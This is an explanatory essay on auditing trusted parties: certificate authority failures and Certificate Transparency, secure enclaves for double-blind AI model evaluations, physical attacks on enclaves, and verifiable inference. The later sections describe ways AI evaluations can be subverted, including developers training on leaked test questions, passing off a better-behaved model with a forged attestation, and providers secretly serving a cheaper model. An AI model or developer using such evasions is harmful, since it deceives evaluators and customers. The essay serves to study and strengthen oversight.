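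Many Ethereum stakers also rely on large services. The biggest, Lido, held 32.5% of the staked ether in May 2022, just short of the third that could stop blocks from becoming final. By June 2026 its share had fallen to 20.7%, mainly because other stakers grew faster, according to Four Pillars (2026). Ethereum has nearly 967,000 validators, but that number is a poor measure of how widely the system is spread, because one owner can run thousands. The Cambridge researchers could find only about 8,500 computers running Ethereum's full software, of which 64% were in cloud or corporate data centres and 31% in the United States.

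### How far the defence goes

Defenders of blockchains point out that Bitcoin and Ethereum have run for years without a central operator, and that most of the big losses happened in systems built on top of them. These thefts are therefore not good evidence that the ledgers themselves are broken. The Ronin and Bybit thieves used valid signatures, and nobody is known to have rewritten Bitcoin's chain with a majority of its computing power.

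But the design alone didn't produce this record. Attackers overpowered Ethereum Classic three times in 2020, according to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025), although it used the same kind of proof of work as Ethereum did then. Ethereum Classic had far fewer miners, so a majority of the mining power cost much less. A new blockchain set up for a small group of companies would have the same problem. The companies could avoid it by letting only named participants add blocks, but then they would again have to count and trust participants.

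The large ledgers have also needed people to step in. When Bitcoin accidentally split into two chains in 2013, developers and pool operators agreed on which branch to abandon. They dealt with the split quickly, as a technology investor recalls in AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), but users had to rely on a handful of people to make the right choice.

Most users also can't easily avoid the layers built on top of a blockchain. Someone who wants to buy ether with dollars needs an exchange, and someone who wants to send it needs software that shows where it is going. A blockchain can free them from trusting a bank to keep the ledger, but they still have to trust the companies that give them access to it.

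### What a ledger can certify

Bitcoin's miners can check a payment because they already have the signature and the earlier payments. They can't check a claim about anything else. If a company puts the hash of a laboratory report in a Bitcoin block, anyone can later confirm that the report existed by the time of that block and that the company hasn't changed it since. But as with Szabo's audit log, nothing stops the company from recording invented results.

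The company hardly needs Bitcoin for this, because an append-only log that outsiders watch can give similar evidence without mining. Neither kind of record would show that an AI developer's claims about its tests were true, or that it had disclosed all its tests. A stock picker could record the hashes of ten different forecasts in January and in December reveal only the one that came true. The ledger would correctly show that he made that forecast eleven months in advance, but his clients could not tell that the other nine hashes were his.

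## What did the failures of web certificate authorities teach about auditing a trusted party?

The stock picker could hide his nine failed forecasts because nobody made him show everything he had recorded. Browser makers now place almost the same demand on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. An authority has to enter a certificate in public logs before most browsers will accept it. The rule grew out of a 2011 break-in at a Dutch authority, which let someone spy on Gmail users in Iran.

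### What a certificate vouches for

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a public key for encrypting the connection. The key alone doesn't show whether it belongs to the bank or to an attacker intercepting the connection. The site therefore also sends a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that this key belongs to this domain name. Before signing, the authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a random string on the site. The browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

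A certificate doesn't show that a site's owner is honest. A fraudster who registers a name that looks like the bank's can get a valid certificate for it.

ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency on the 2011 break-in, reported that a browser's list held about 600 authorities. The browser would accept any of them for any site. Even if Google bought its certificates from the most careful authority, browsers would still accept a certificate for google.com from the most careless one. The corruption threshold was therefore zero, since a single compromised authority could put any site at risk. If each of 600 authorities had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 45%. ENISA also pointed out that users had no way to choose a safer authority, so websites had little incentive to choose one.

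### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between Dutch notaries, and later issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior, reconstructs a 2011 attack on the company. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached its certificate-signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011) lists the names on them, including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Mossad.

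DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when an automatic test that had been out of order started working again and found certificates that did not match the company's records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found, but missed one that covered all of Google's subdomains. It hired a security firm and by the end of the month believed that it had contained the intrusion. It did not promptly tell its customers or the government.

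On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had shown him a strange warning. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and the certificate he was sent had failed it. A browser without that check would have accepted the certificate. DigiNotar revoked it the next day, seven weeks after the intruder had created it.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues estimated the number of victims from the requests that browsers send to an authority to check whether a certificate is still valid. Requests about the false Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several people can share an address and some older browsers don't send these requests. Prins found that the requests began to rise steeply on 4 August, so the mass interception probably lasted a little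 under four weeks. ENISA wrote that the eavesdropping lasted longer, almost two months.

DigiNotar's own records were little help to the investigators. The company kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so investigators could not take the absence of a suspicious entry as proof that nothing had happened. The server that browsers used to check certificates also normally replied "good" when it had no record of a certificate. DigiNotar had no record of issuing the false Google certificate, so its server confirmed that certificate as good.

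Nobody could list all the false certificates, so browser makers had to stop accepting any certificate from DigiNotar, which caused serious trouble for many legitimate Dutch websites. The Dutch government took control of DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year and certified its "management system" for issuing certificates. Yet Prins found outdated software on the public web servers and a single, rather weak password that gave access to all the signing servers. Even a stricter annual audit might not have caught the false certificates, because the auditor would have had to rely on company records that the intruder could change.

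Comodo, a much larger authority, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011. According to Bassill's *DigiNotar*, the attacker obtained nine false certificates through an Italian reseller. Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA remarked that an authority of that size was arguably too large to fail. If browsers had suddenly stopped accepting its certificates, much of the secure web would have stopped working.

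### How Certificate Transparency works

Google engineers submitted a design for public certificate logs to an internet standards body in 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*. The system works as follows:

1. A certificate authority drafts a certificate and sends the draft to several logs.
2. Each log's operator sends back a signed and dated promise to add it to the log within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
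3. The authority includes these promises in the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
4. Each operator adds the certificate to the end of its log, which is a Merkle tree, and publishes a signed copy of the new root.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the promises. Many browsers reject a certificate that doesn't have promises from at least two logs.
6. Anyone can download the logs and search them. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, look for certificates that the owner did not request.

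A small log is enough to show what the operator can prove. Suppose that on Monday a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D, and C is a false certificate for google.com. The certificates' hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the hashes of the two pairs are *ab* and *cd*, and Monday's root is *abcd*.

On Tuesday the operator adds E and F. It hashes *e* and *f* together to get *ef*, then hashes *abcd* with *ef* to get Tuesday's root.

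An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log, and it works like the earlier proof that a bid belonged to a collection. For C, the operator supplies *d*, *ab* and *ef*, and the checker uses them to recompute Tuesday's root.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. Someone who saved Monday's root, *abcd*, needs only *ef* to check this. They hash the two together and confirm that the result is Tuesday's root. If the operator had replaced C with a harmless certificate X to hide the false certificate, Tuesday's root would depend on *abxd* instead. To pass the check, the operator would then have to find a value that gives the same root when hashed with *abcd*, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

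On Wednesday the operator adds G and H. It now combines *ef* with *gh*, then combines the result with *abcd*. Tuesday's root does not appear in the new tree, so the proof is slightly longer and consists of *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The checker uses the first two to rebuild Tuesday's root, then uses all three to rebuild Wednesday's. Because *abcd* and *ef* go into both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. Consistency proofs, like inclusion proofs, stay short even when the log is very large.

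None of this prevents an authority from signing a false certificate. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the goal as detecting such certificates once they exist. If the system had existed in 2011, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's false certificate unless it was in public logs. Logging it would have given Google more than three weeks to find it before the mass interception began on 4 August. An attacker who needs only an hour could still succeed, since the log entry may take a day to appear, and the domain owner then has to notice it and get the certificate revoked.

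### Symantec

The logs proved useful within months of January 2015, when Chrome began to require them for extended validation certificates. For these certificates, an authority also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. On 14 September that year, Thawte, a brand owned by Symantec, produced a draft of one for google.com without Google's permission. Google's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that the company found the draft in its own log and in one run by DigiCert, another authority.

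Symantec said that the certificate came from an internal test. After an audit, it disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Google's staff then found several more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, so its first audit had missed about seven eighths of the total. The trade news site SecurityWeek reports that Symantec had also issued more than 2,400 test certificates for unregistered domains.

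According to SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates*, Andrew Ayer, the founder of a monitoring company, searched the logs in January 2017 and found more than 100 wrongly issued certificates for names such as example.com and test.com. The case file kept by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, dates some of the example.com certificates to 14 July 2016, six months before Ayer found them.

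The logs could show that these certificates existed but not why Symantec had issued them, so people had to ask. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Google concluded that it could no longer rely on Symantec's systems.

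Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and nearly all the rest in October. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. ENISA had worried that some authorities were too large to fail, and browser makers dealt with that problem by giving websites more than a year to replace their certificates.

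### Entrust

The case against Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, relied much less on false certificates. When an authority breaks the industry's rules, browser makers expect it to publish an incident report that explains what went wrong and what it will change. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of such reports, in which Google saw repeated failures to follow the rules and unkept promises to improve. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) traces Entrust's difficulties with Mozilla and other browser makers to 2020.

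Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events had "no security implications". He may well have been right, and Google did not claim that anyone had used an Entrust certificate in an attack. It argued that an authority which repeatedly fails to fix small problems is likely to handle a serious one badly. That is a judgement about competence, and reasonable people could have disagreed about when such failures justify withdrawing trust.

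Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. Those issued up to 11 November that year would continue to work until they expired. Chrome determines when a certificate was issued from the dates on the log operators' promises, because the authority writes the date in the certificate and could backdate it. Cloudflare notes that Mozilla also stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, which then arranged to offer its customers certificates from another authority, SSL.com.

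### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Public logs of certificates help only if somebody checks them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Anyone able to impersonate this service could see which sites people visit and send them to fake ones. Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in public logs, but nobody publicly reported them until September 2025.

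Fina said it had issued the certificates during internal tests in which somebody entered the wrong address. It had revoked nine of them, one after 59 seconds, though this may have been part of the test. The other three were still valid when Zhang (2025) publicly described the certificates in *Incident Report* on 3 September. A user had raised the matter on the forum Hacker News two days earlier. Cloudflare had also received two private reports, but its staff misjudged both and began to respond only after a message on a public mailing list.

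Cloudflare helped build Certificate Transparency, operates logs, and sells a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. By its own account, it still "failed three times". Its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It had not built adequate filters, so staff could not keep up with alerts about the huge number of certificates it manages. Because there were so many alerts, it had not switched them on for all its domains. A small business with one website would receive far fewer alerts, but it probably has nobody whose job is to read them.

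Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina chose to log its test certificates, which might otherwise never have been discovered. Unlike browsers, most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service do not require certificates to be in a log.

The risk was probably small. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. An attacker would also have needed a matching private key and a way to intercept the victims' traffic. Fina said it had kept the keys in its own controlled environment and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but admitted it could not be certain.

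The Fina certificates went unreported for more than eighteen months, compared with seven weeks for DigiNotar's false Google certificate. DigiNotar's certificate was heavily used, and one of the intended victims saw a warning. Nobody seems to have been harmed by Fina's, so only someone who searched the logs could have found them.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest log operator could show different versions of its log to different people. In the example above, the operator could keep one tree that includes the false certificate C and another that has the harmless X in its place. It would show the first tree to the victim's browser and the second to Google. Each tree has valid inclusion proofs and grows consistently, so neither the victim nor Google can detect the deception alone.

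People who use a log could detect that its operator is showing them different versions by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same log at the same size, both signed by the operator, prove that it cheated. But users may not know of each other, and an attacker who controls a victim's connection can stop the victim from comparing roots with others. Independent witnesses could help by signing each root after checking that it extends the last one they saw. If browsers required signatures from, say, three out of five witnesses, the operator would have to deceive or corrupt three of them to get a second version accepted.

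Browsers usually don't ask for an inclusion proof either. Asking a log for one would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting, and the browser would have to wait if the operator had not yet added the certificate. Browsers therefore mostly accept the operator's signed promise to add the certificate. An operator could break this promise, and only someone who had seen both the certificate and the log would find out. Asking for promises from two operators helps, unless they collude or the same attacker has stolen both their keys.

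### The logs in 2026

Running a log is expensive, and the volunteers and companies that do it receive little in return. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, would stop adding to its logs of the original design in November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt now runs two main logs of a newer design, Sycamore and Willow (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*). In the new design, the operator publishes the tree as ordinary files that anyone can copy, so it no longer has to calculate a separate answer for each request. The software behind Let's Encrypt's logs also adds a certificate to the tree before it signs the promise, which removes most of the delay that an attacker could exploit.

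Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) calls the new logs cheaper to run and easier to copy. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by MerkleMap, a company that runs a search service for the logs, disputes the claim that the old logs cost Let's Encrypt nearly a million dollars a year. It calculates that 20 terabytes of storage on Amazon's servers would cost $27,600 a year, and estimates that the whole database would cost no more than $200,000. MerkleMap also said it would not support the new design, which matters because a log is less useful if the services that search it for domain owners refuse to read it.

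In mid-2025 browser makers accepted the new logs but, as a precaution, still required a promise from at least one log of the old kind. DeBlasio, writing for Chrome in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025), said that only one operator had applied with a new log, so nobody yet knew how reliable the software was. By March 2026 there were more new logs, but Suvorov, who was testing a monitoring program, found in *Static CT Logs* (2026) that most of them ran one of two pieces of software. A serious bug in either could affect many operators at once, as could a bug in the shared software in the Danish auction.

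Operators also close old logs once the certificates in them have expired. In May 2026, DigiCert gave nine days' notice that it would switch off several logs (Roos, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, a software engineer, asked Roos to copy the ones that were not yet in a public archive to it. Expired certificates can't be used in an attack, but researchers need them to study an authority's record over several years, and that kind of evidence counted against Entrust.

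In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A false certificate will then be useful for less time, even if nobody notices it. But a website that needed one certificate a year will need at least eight, so domain owners will have many more legitimate log entries to sort through. Cloudflare was already struggling with too many alerts under the old limit.

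### Why exposure led to action

Symantec lost its business because four conditions held together, and a similar scheme for auditing some other trusted party would need all of them.

The record has to be complete. Certificate Transparency comes close because an authority gains little by leaving a certificate out of the logs. A certificate is useful only when somebody shows it to a browser, and the browser can refuse one that isn't logged. The DNS programs that rely on Cloudflare's lookup service don't check the logs, so there a complete record depended on Fina choosing to log its certificates. Complete logging is also easier because certificates contain almost nothing secret, though they can reveal the names of a company's internal servers.

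Somebody also needs a reason to read the record. Google was protecting its own name, and Ayer ran a business that searched the logs. The authorities did not choose or pay either of them for this work, whereas a company normally pays its own auditor.

Auditing a log requires a clear rule for recognising a wrong entry. The industry's rules require an authority to check that an applicant controls the domain or address. A certificate for example.com is therefore wrong if the domain's owner never asked for it, whatever the authority intended. The owner can tell this from the entry alone, without inspecting the authority's offices or understanding its software. Most records are harder to judge. For example, readers of a log of the software that an AI service runs would still have to work out whether the software was any good.

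Finally, somebody must be able to punish the offender. Symantec was caught in 2015, apologised and carried on. It lost its position only when browser makers decided to stop accepting its certificates, which they could do with a software update, without a court or regulator.

This makes browser makers trusted third parties themselves. They decide which authorities and logs to accept, and a user whose browser includes a careless authority is exposed even if every other browser has removed it. Google makes the most widely used browser, operates logs, owns some of the websites that attackers most want to impersonate, and runs a certificate authority that competes with those it judges. It argued its case against Symantec on a public mailing list, where others could examine the evidence, and other browser makers reached their own decisions. But an authority that loses the argument has no obvious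 way to appeal. Google's decisions also don't apply to Chrome on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent it from using its own list of accepted authorities, so Apple decided whether to accept certificates from Entrust there.

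## Can secure hardware take the place of a trusted auditor?

Google could search the certificate logs for forgeries because certificates contain almost nothing secret. But when an outside evaluator tests an AI model, both sides have secrets to protect. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, which rivals could copy. The evaluator doesn't want to hand over its questions, because a model that has trained on them will score better than it should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that roughly half of the 31 models they tested had trained on evaluation questions. Evaluators who send their questions through the developer's normal interface have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them, and even an honest developer might accidentally train on them.

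Multiparty computation could protect both secrets, but at PUMA's speed, 1,000 questions to a small model would take over a year. Computation is much faster in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's owner.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Suppose a developer and an evaluator agree to run a test in an enclave on a rented server.

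1. The developer starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. The key stays in a part of the chip that no software can read, so the cloud company's own programs see only encrypted data.
2. The chip measures the software as it loads. In a typical design, a register starts at zero. Its value then becomes the hash of the old value together with the first program, then the hash of that result together with the second program, and so on. The final value is the measurement, and changing any program changes it.
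3. The enclave creates a key pair for receiving data, and the evaluator sends it a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the enclave's public key and the random number. This signed report is the remote attestation.
4. The evaluator checks the signature. The chip derives its signing key from a secret that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording.
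5. The evaluator compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts its questions with the enclave's public key and sends them. The developer makes the same checks and sends the weights.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends out the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The report has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise the cloud company could send the evaluator a genuine report along with the company's own key, and the evaluator would encrypt the questions in a way the company could read.

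To know which measurement to expect, the evaluator needs software that anyone can compile from public source code into exactly the same bytes. It can then build the software and calculate the measurement itself, or ask someone it trusts to do so. Without such a reproducible build, the evaluator knows only that the enclave is running some fixed program.

A matching measurement doesn't show that the program is safe to use. If the approved program sends every question to the developer, the attestation is still valid. The measurement can also miss something important, such as a setting read at start-up that tells the program to save every prompt. If the measurement covers the program but not the setting, the evaluator can't tell whether the enclave is saving its questions. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits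 found gaps in measurement to be a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service.

Reviewing the program is harder if the developer also wants to hide the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include matrix multiplication but not functions that open network connections.

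### Who is still trusted

The developer and the evaluator depend on more than a lack of collusion between the cloud provider and the chip maker, although Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave would require the two to collude.

Attestation reports from secure hardware depend on the chip maker to design the chip correctly and guard its keys. Anyone who steals a chip's signing key can produce a valid report for any measurement without running the software. Someone who steals the maker's certification keys can certify chips that don't exist. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them.

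The parties also depend on whoever reviewed the code in the enclave, and on whoever checks the attestation if they don't check it themselves. They depend on the people who guard the machine too, since someone who can open the server may be able to get around the chip's protections.

An enclave doesn't guarantee fairness either, because its host can switch it off or cut its connection. If the developer hosts the enclave and both sides are supposed to receive the score, the developer could take its own copy and block the evaluator's. The enclave should therefore send the score to the evaluator first.

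### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in three steps. First, optionally, an enclave compresses the developer's model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. Second, the developer and the auditor each send their encrypted material to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the result with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Third, a customer uses the model inside an enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the published audit.

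The researchers ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries, and conversations that might provoke toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on an ordinary server and the uncompressed model on a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs AI models.

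| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Ordinary server, 4 processor cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary server but cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because Amazon's enclaves need a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this figure matches the ordinary server. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

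Even so, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take this slow prototype about 30 hours and cost less than $12.

Compression is a more serious problem than cost. Schnabl and colleagues want people to accept an audit of the compressed model as a good approximation of an audit of the full one. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but the full model answered 7.5 percentage points more questions correctly. A dangerous ability could likewise be weaker in the version the auditor tests than in the one the developer sells. Enclaves that include a GPU largely avoid this problem, because they can run a model of this size uncompressed.

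### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried such an enclave with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither side used anything secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. A researcher wrote the test program using made-up versions of the model and the data, and staff at both organisations reviewed and approved it. The researcher then ran it on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

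The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the participants spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. With a real model and a real test, lawyers and security staff would probably need far longer to agree. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the pilot didn't reach its main goal of protecting material that the two organisations wanted to keep secret.

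On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test that did involve real secrets. Two outside organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

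Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the evaluators' questions. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in the technical report, where they acknowledge that Gemini relied on some proprietary Google code that the evaluators couldn't inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and Google owned the data centre.

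An evaluator who suspected Google of deliberately stealing the questions would therefore still have to trust Google in several ways. The enclave protects better against accidents, such as an ordinary server log that later ends up in training data. Such accidents are a real problem, and a promise not to keep the questions does less to prevent them.

Even with the enclave, the test depended on the auditor's judgement, because AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's answers and decided which were harmful. An enclave can protect the secrets and run the test correctly, but people still have to choose good questions and assess the answers.

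The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software, and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

### Apple's public log

Some consumer services already use attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and records the measurement of each version in a public append-only log. The phone sends a request only to a server whose attested measurement is in the log, much as a browser accepts only logged certificates. Apple therefore couldn't route one user's requests to a version that spied on them without recording that version's measurement in the public log.

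According to Gloria Z, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil have built services with a similar design. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar Microsoft service that publishes a list of the approved versions of its model, software and system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

Apple designed the chips and wrote both the server software and the program on the phone that checks the attestation. A user who thinks Apple would lie about all three gains little from the log. But the design should make it much harder for a rogue employee or an outside hacker to read people's requests unnoticed.

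### Attacks on the machine itself

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on server enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All of them require physical access to the server. The equipment for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where researchers developed the attack. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM and WireTap work only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two companies' latest enclaves.

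The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers used it to extract secret keys from both companies' enclaves, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. They could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor's enclave.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand attackers with physical access. SC Media reports that neither plans to fix the problem. Their position is reasonable for a company that rents servers and worries about hackers or other tenants, since data centres have cameras and locked cages. It is less reassuring when the customer wants protection from the data centre's owner. The Gemini test used an Intel TDX enclave and an Nvidia H100 in Google's own cloud.

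The 2025 attacks show that an attacker with access to the server can recover the data without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in claiming that a cloud provider couldn't do so even by physically inspecting the memory.

Guarding one data centre may not be enough. An attacker could buy a server with the right kind of chip, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to sign false reports about an enclave somewhere else. The evaluator can prevent this by accepting reports only from chips whose location it knows.

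Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. Suppose each of three enclaves independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised, and could confirm the same false result, is one in a million. But each enclave must hold the weights and questions, so the chance that at least one could leak them rises to about 3%. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, so the real chance of all three being compromised is probably much higher.

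### How large a model can run this way?

The Gemini test used a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The think tank Pour Demain has run GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight larger chips in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave made the model 6.7% slower. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

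Auditors often want to look inside a model as well as read its answers. When Pour Demain added a tool that copies the model's internal values, the enclave's overhead rose to 33.4%. Normally, an AI chip can replay a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, so the main processor sends only one command. The tool doesn't work with recordings, so the processor has to send hundreds of commands, and the enclave has to encrypt the traffic.

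These percentages leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for what appears to be a different model. A task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. An auditor can therefore expect the whole arrangement to take about five times as long as ordinary use. That is still practical for many tests, and better software could probably reduce the slowdown.

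Current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running or training the largest models at scale, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. GLM-5.1 takes up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and the summary refers to frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. Models of that size would need many servers working together, with encrypted connections between them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 pilot that even the timing of messages between the chips might reveal secrets about the model.

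### Who owns the building?

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers enclaves "probably enough to get us started" with checking commercial AI models. He also thinks the method from the 2024 pilot could be used at scale today, but a test with GPT-2 and five rows of data is weak evidence for that. He wouldn't rely on enclaves to protect state secrets, and thinks betting on them might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

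Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but not on its behalf, thinks today's enclaves are too vulnerable to use for enforcing a treaty. The country under inspection would own the machines and might influence the chip makers. But Gloria Z thinks most of the weaknesses can be fixed through years of testing and through chip designs that outsiders can inspect, and that demand for private AI services will fund much of this work. The hardest problem is that everyone has to trust the few companies that create and certify the chips' keys.

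Commercial demand will probably do more to get software flaws fixed than to get physical attacks stopped. Gloria Z acknowledges that a company gains little by protecting its product against a hostile state. Intel and AMD have already declined to fix TEE.fail, a physical attack.

For an ordinary commercial evaluation, though, a developer has little reason to attack its own server. Stealing test questions would risk a scandal, and the developer could probably raise its score more safely by training the model on similar ones. If the developer hosts the enclave, its weights also stay in its own building. The evaluator could check for leaks by holding back half of its questions. If the developer's next model does much better on the used questions than on the unused ones, the used ones have probably leaked. This check doesn't help if the questions are themselves dangerous, such as detailed questions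 about biological weapons, because a single leak could do harm.

A developer with a stolen attestation key could also run the test on a better-behaved model and sign a report that names the real one. If the stakes are high enough to make this likely, the evaluator needs someone to guard the server. Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Its guards would be trusted third parties, but they would only have to keep people away from the machines and wouldn't need to see the weights or the questions.

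## Can a developer prove which model produced an answer?

The text people receive from a language model over the internet doesn't show which model wrote it. Wang (2026) points out in *NANOZK* that a provider could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, compress the advertised model heavily, or send back a stored answer without its customers noticing. Attestation by secure hardware helps, unless somebody has extracted the chip's signing key. Verifiable inference is evidence that a given model computed a given output from a given input. Some cryptographers want to supply this evidence as a mathematical proof that doesn't depend on any chip.

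Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

Here *W* is the model's weights, which the provider fixed in advance by publishing a commitment to them. The prompt is *x*, the answer is *y*, and *F* is the exact procedure for running the model.

The last input, *r*, is a random seed. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. If the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and the software answers "yes" whenever *r* is below 0.6, a provider that could choose *r* could get either answer while running the right model correctly. To prevent this, Solberg's system, Sable, derives the seed from a random number that the customer supplies.

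A customer mainly wants to know that they got the model they paid for. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly passes requests to a cheaper model. An auditor worries instead that the developer may submit one model for testing and sell another. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also thinks such proofs could help regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models.

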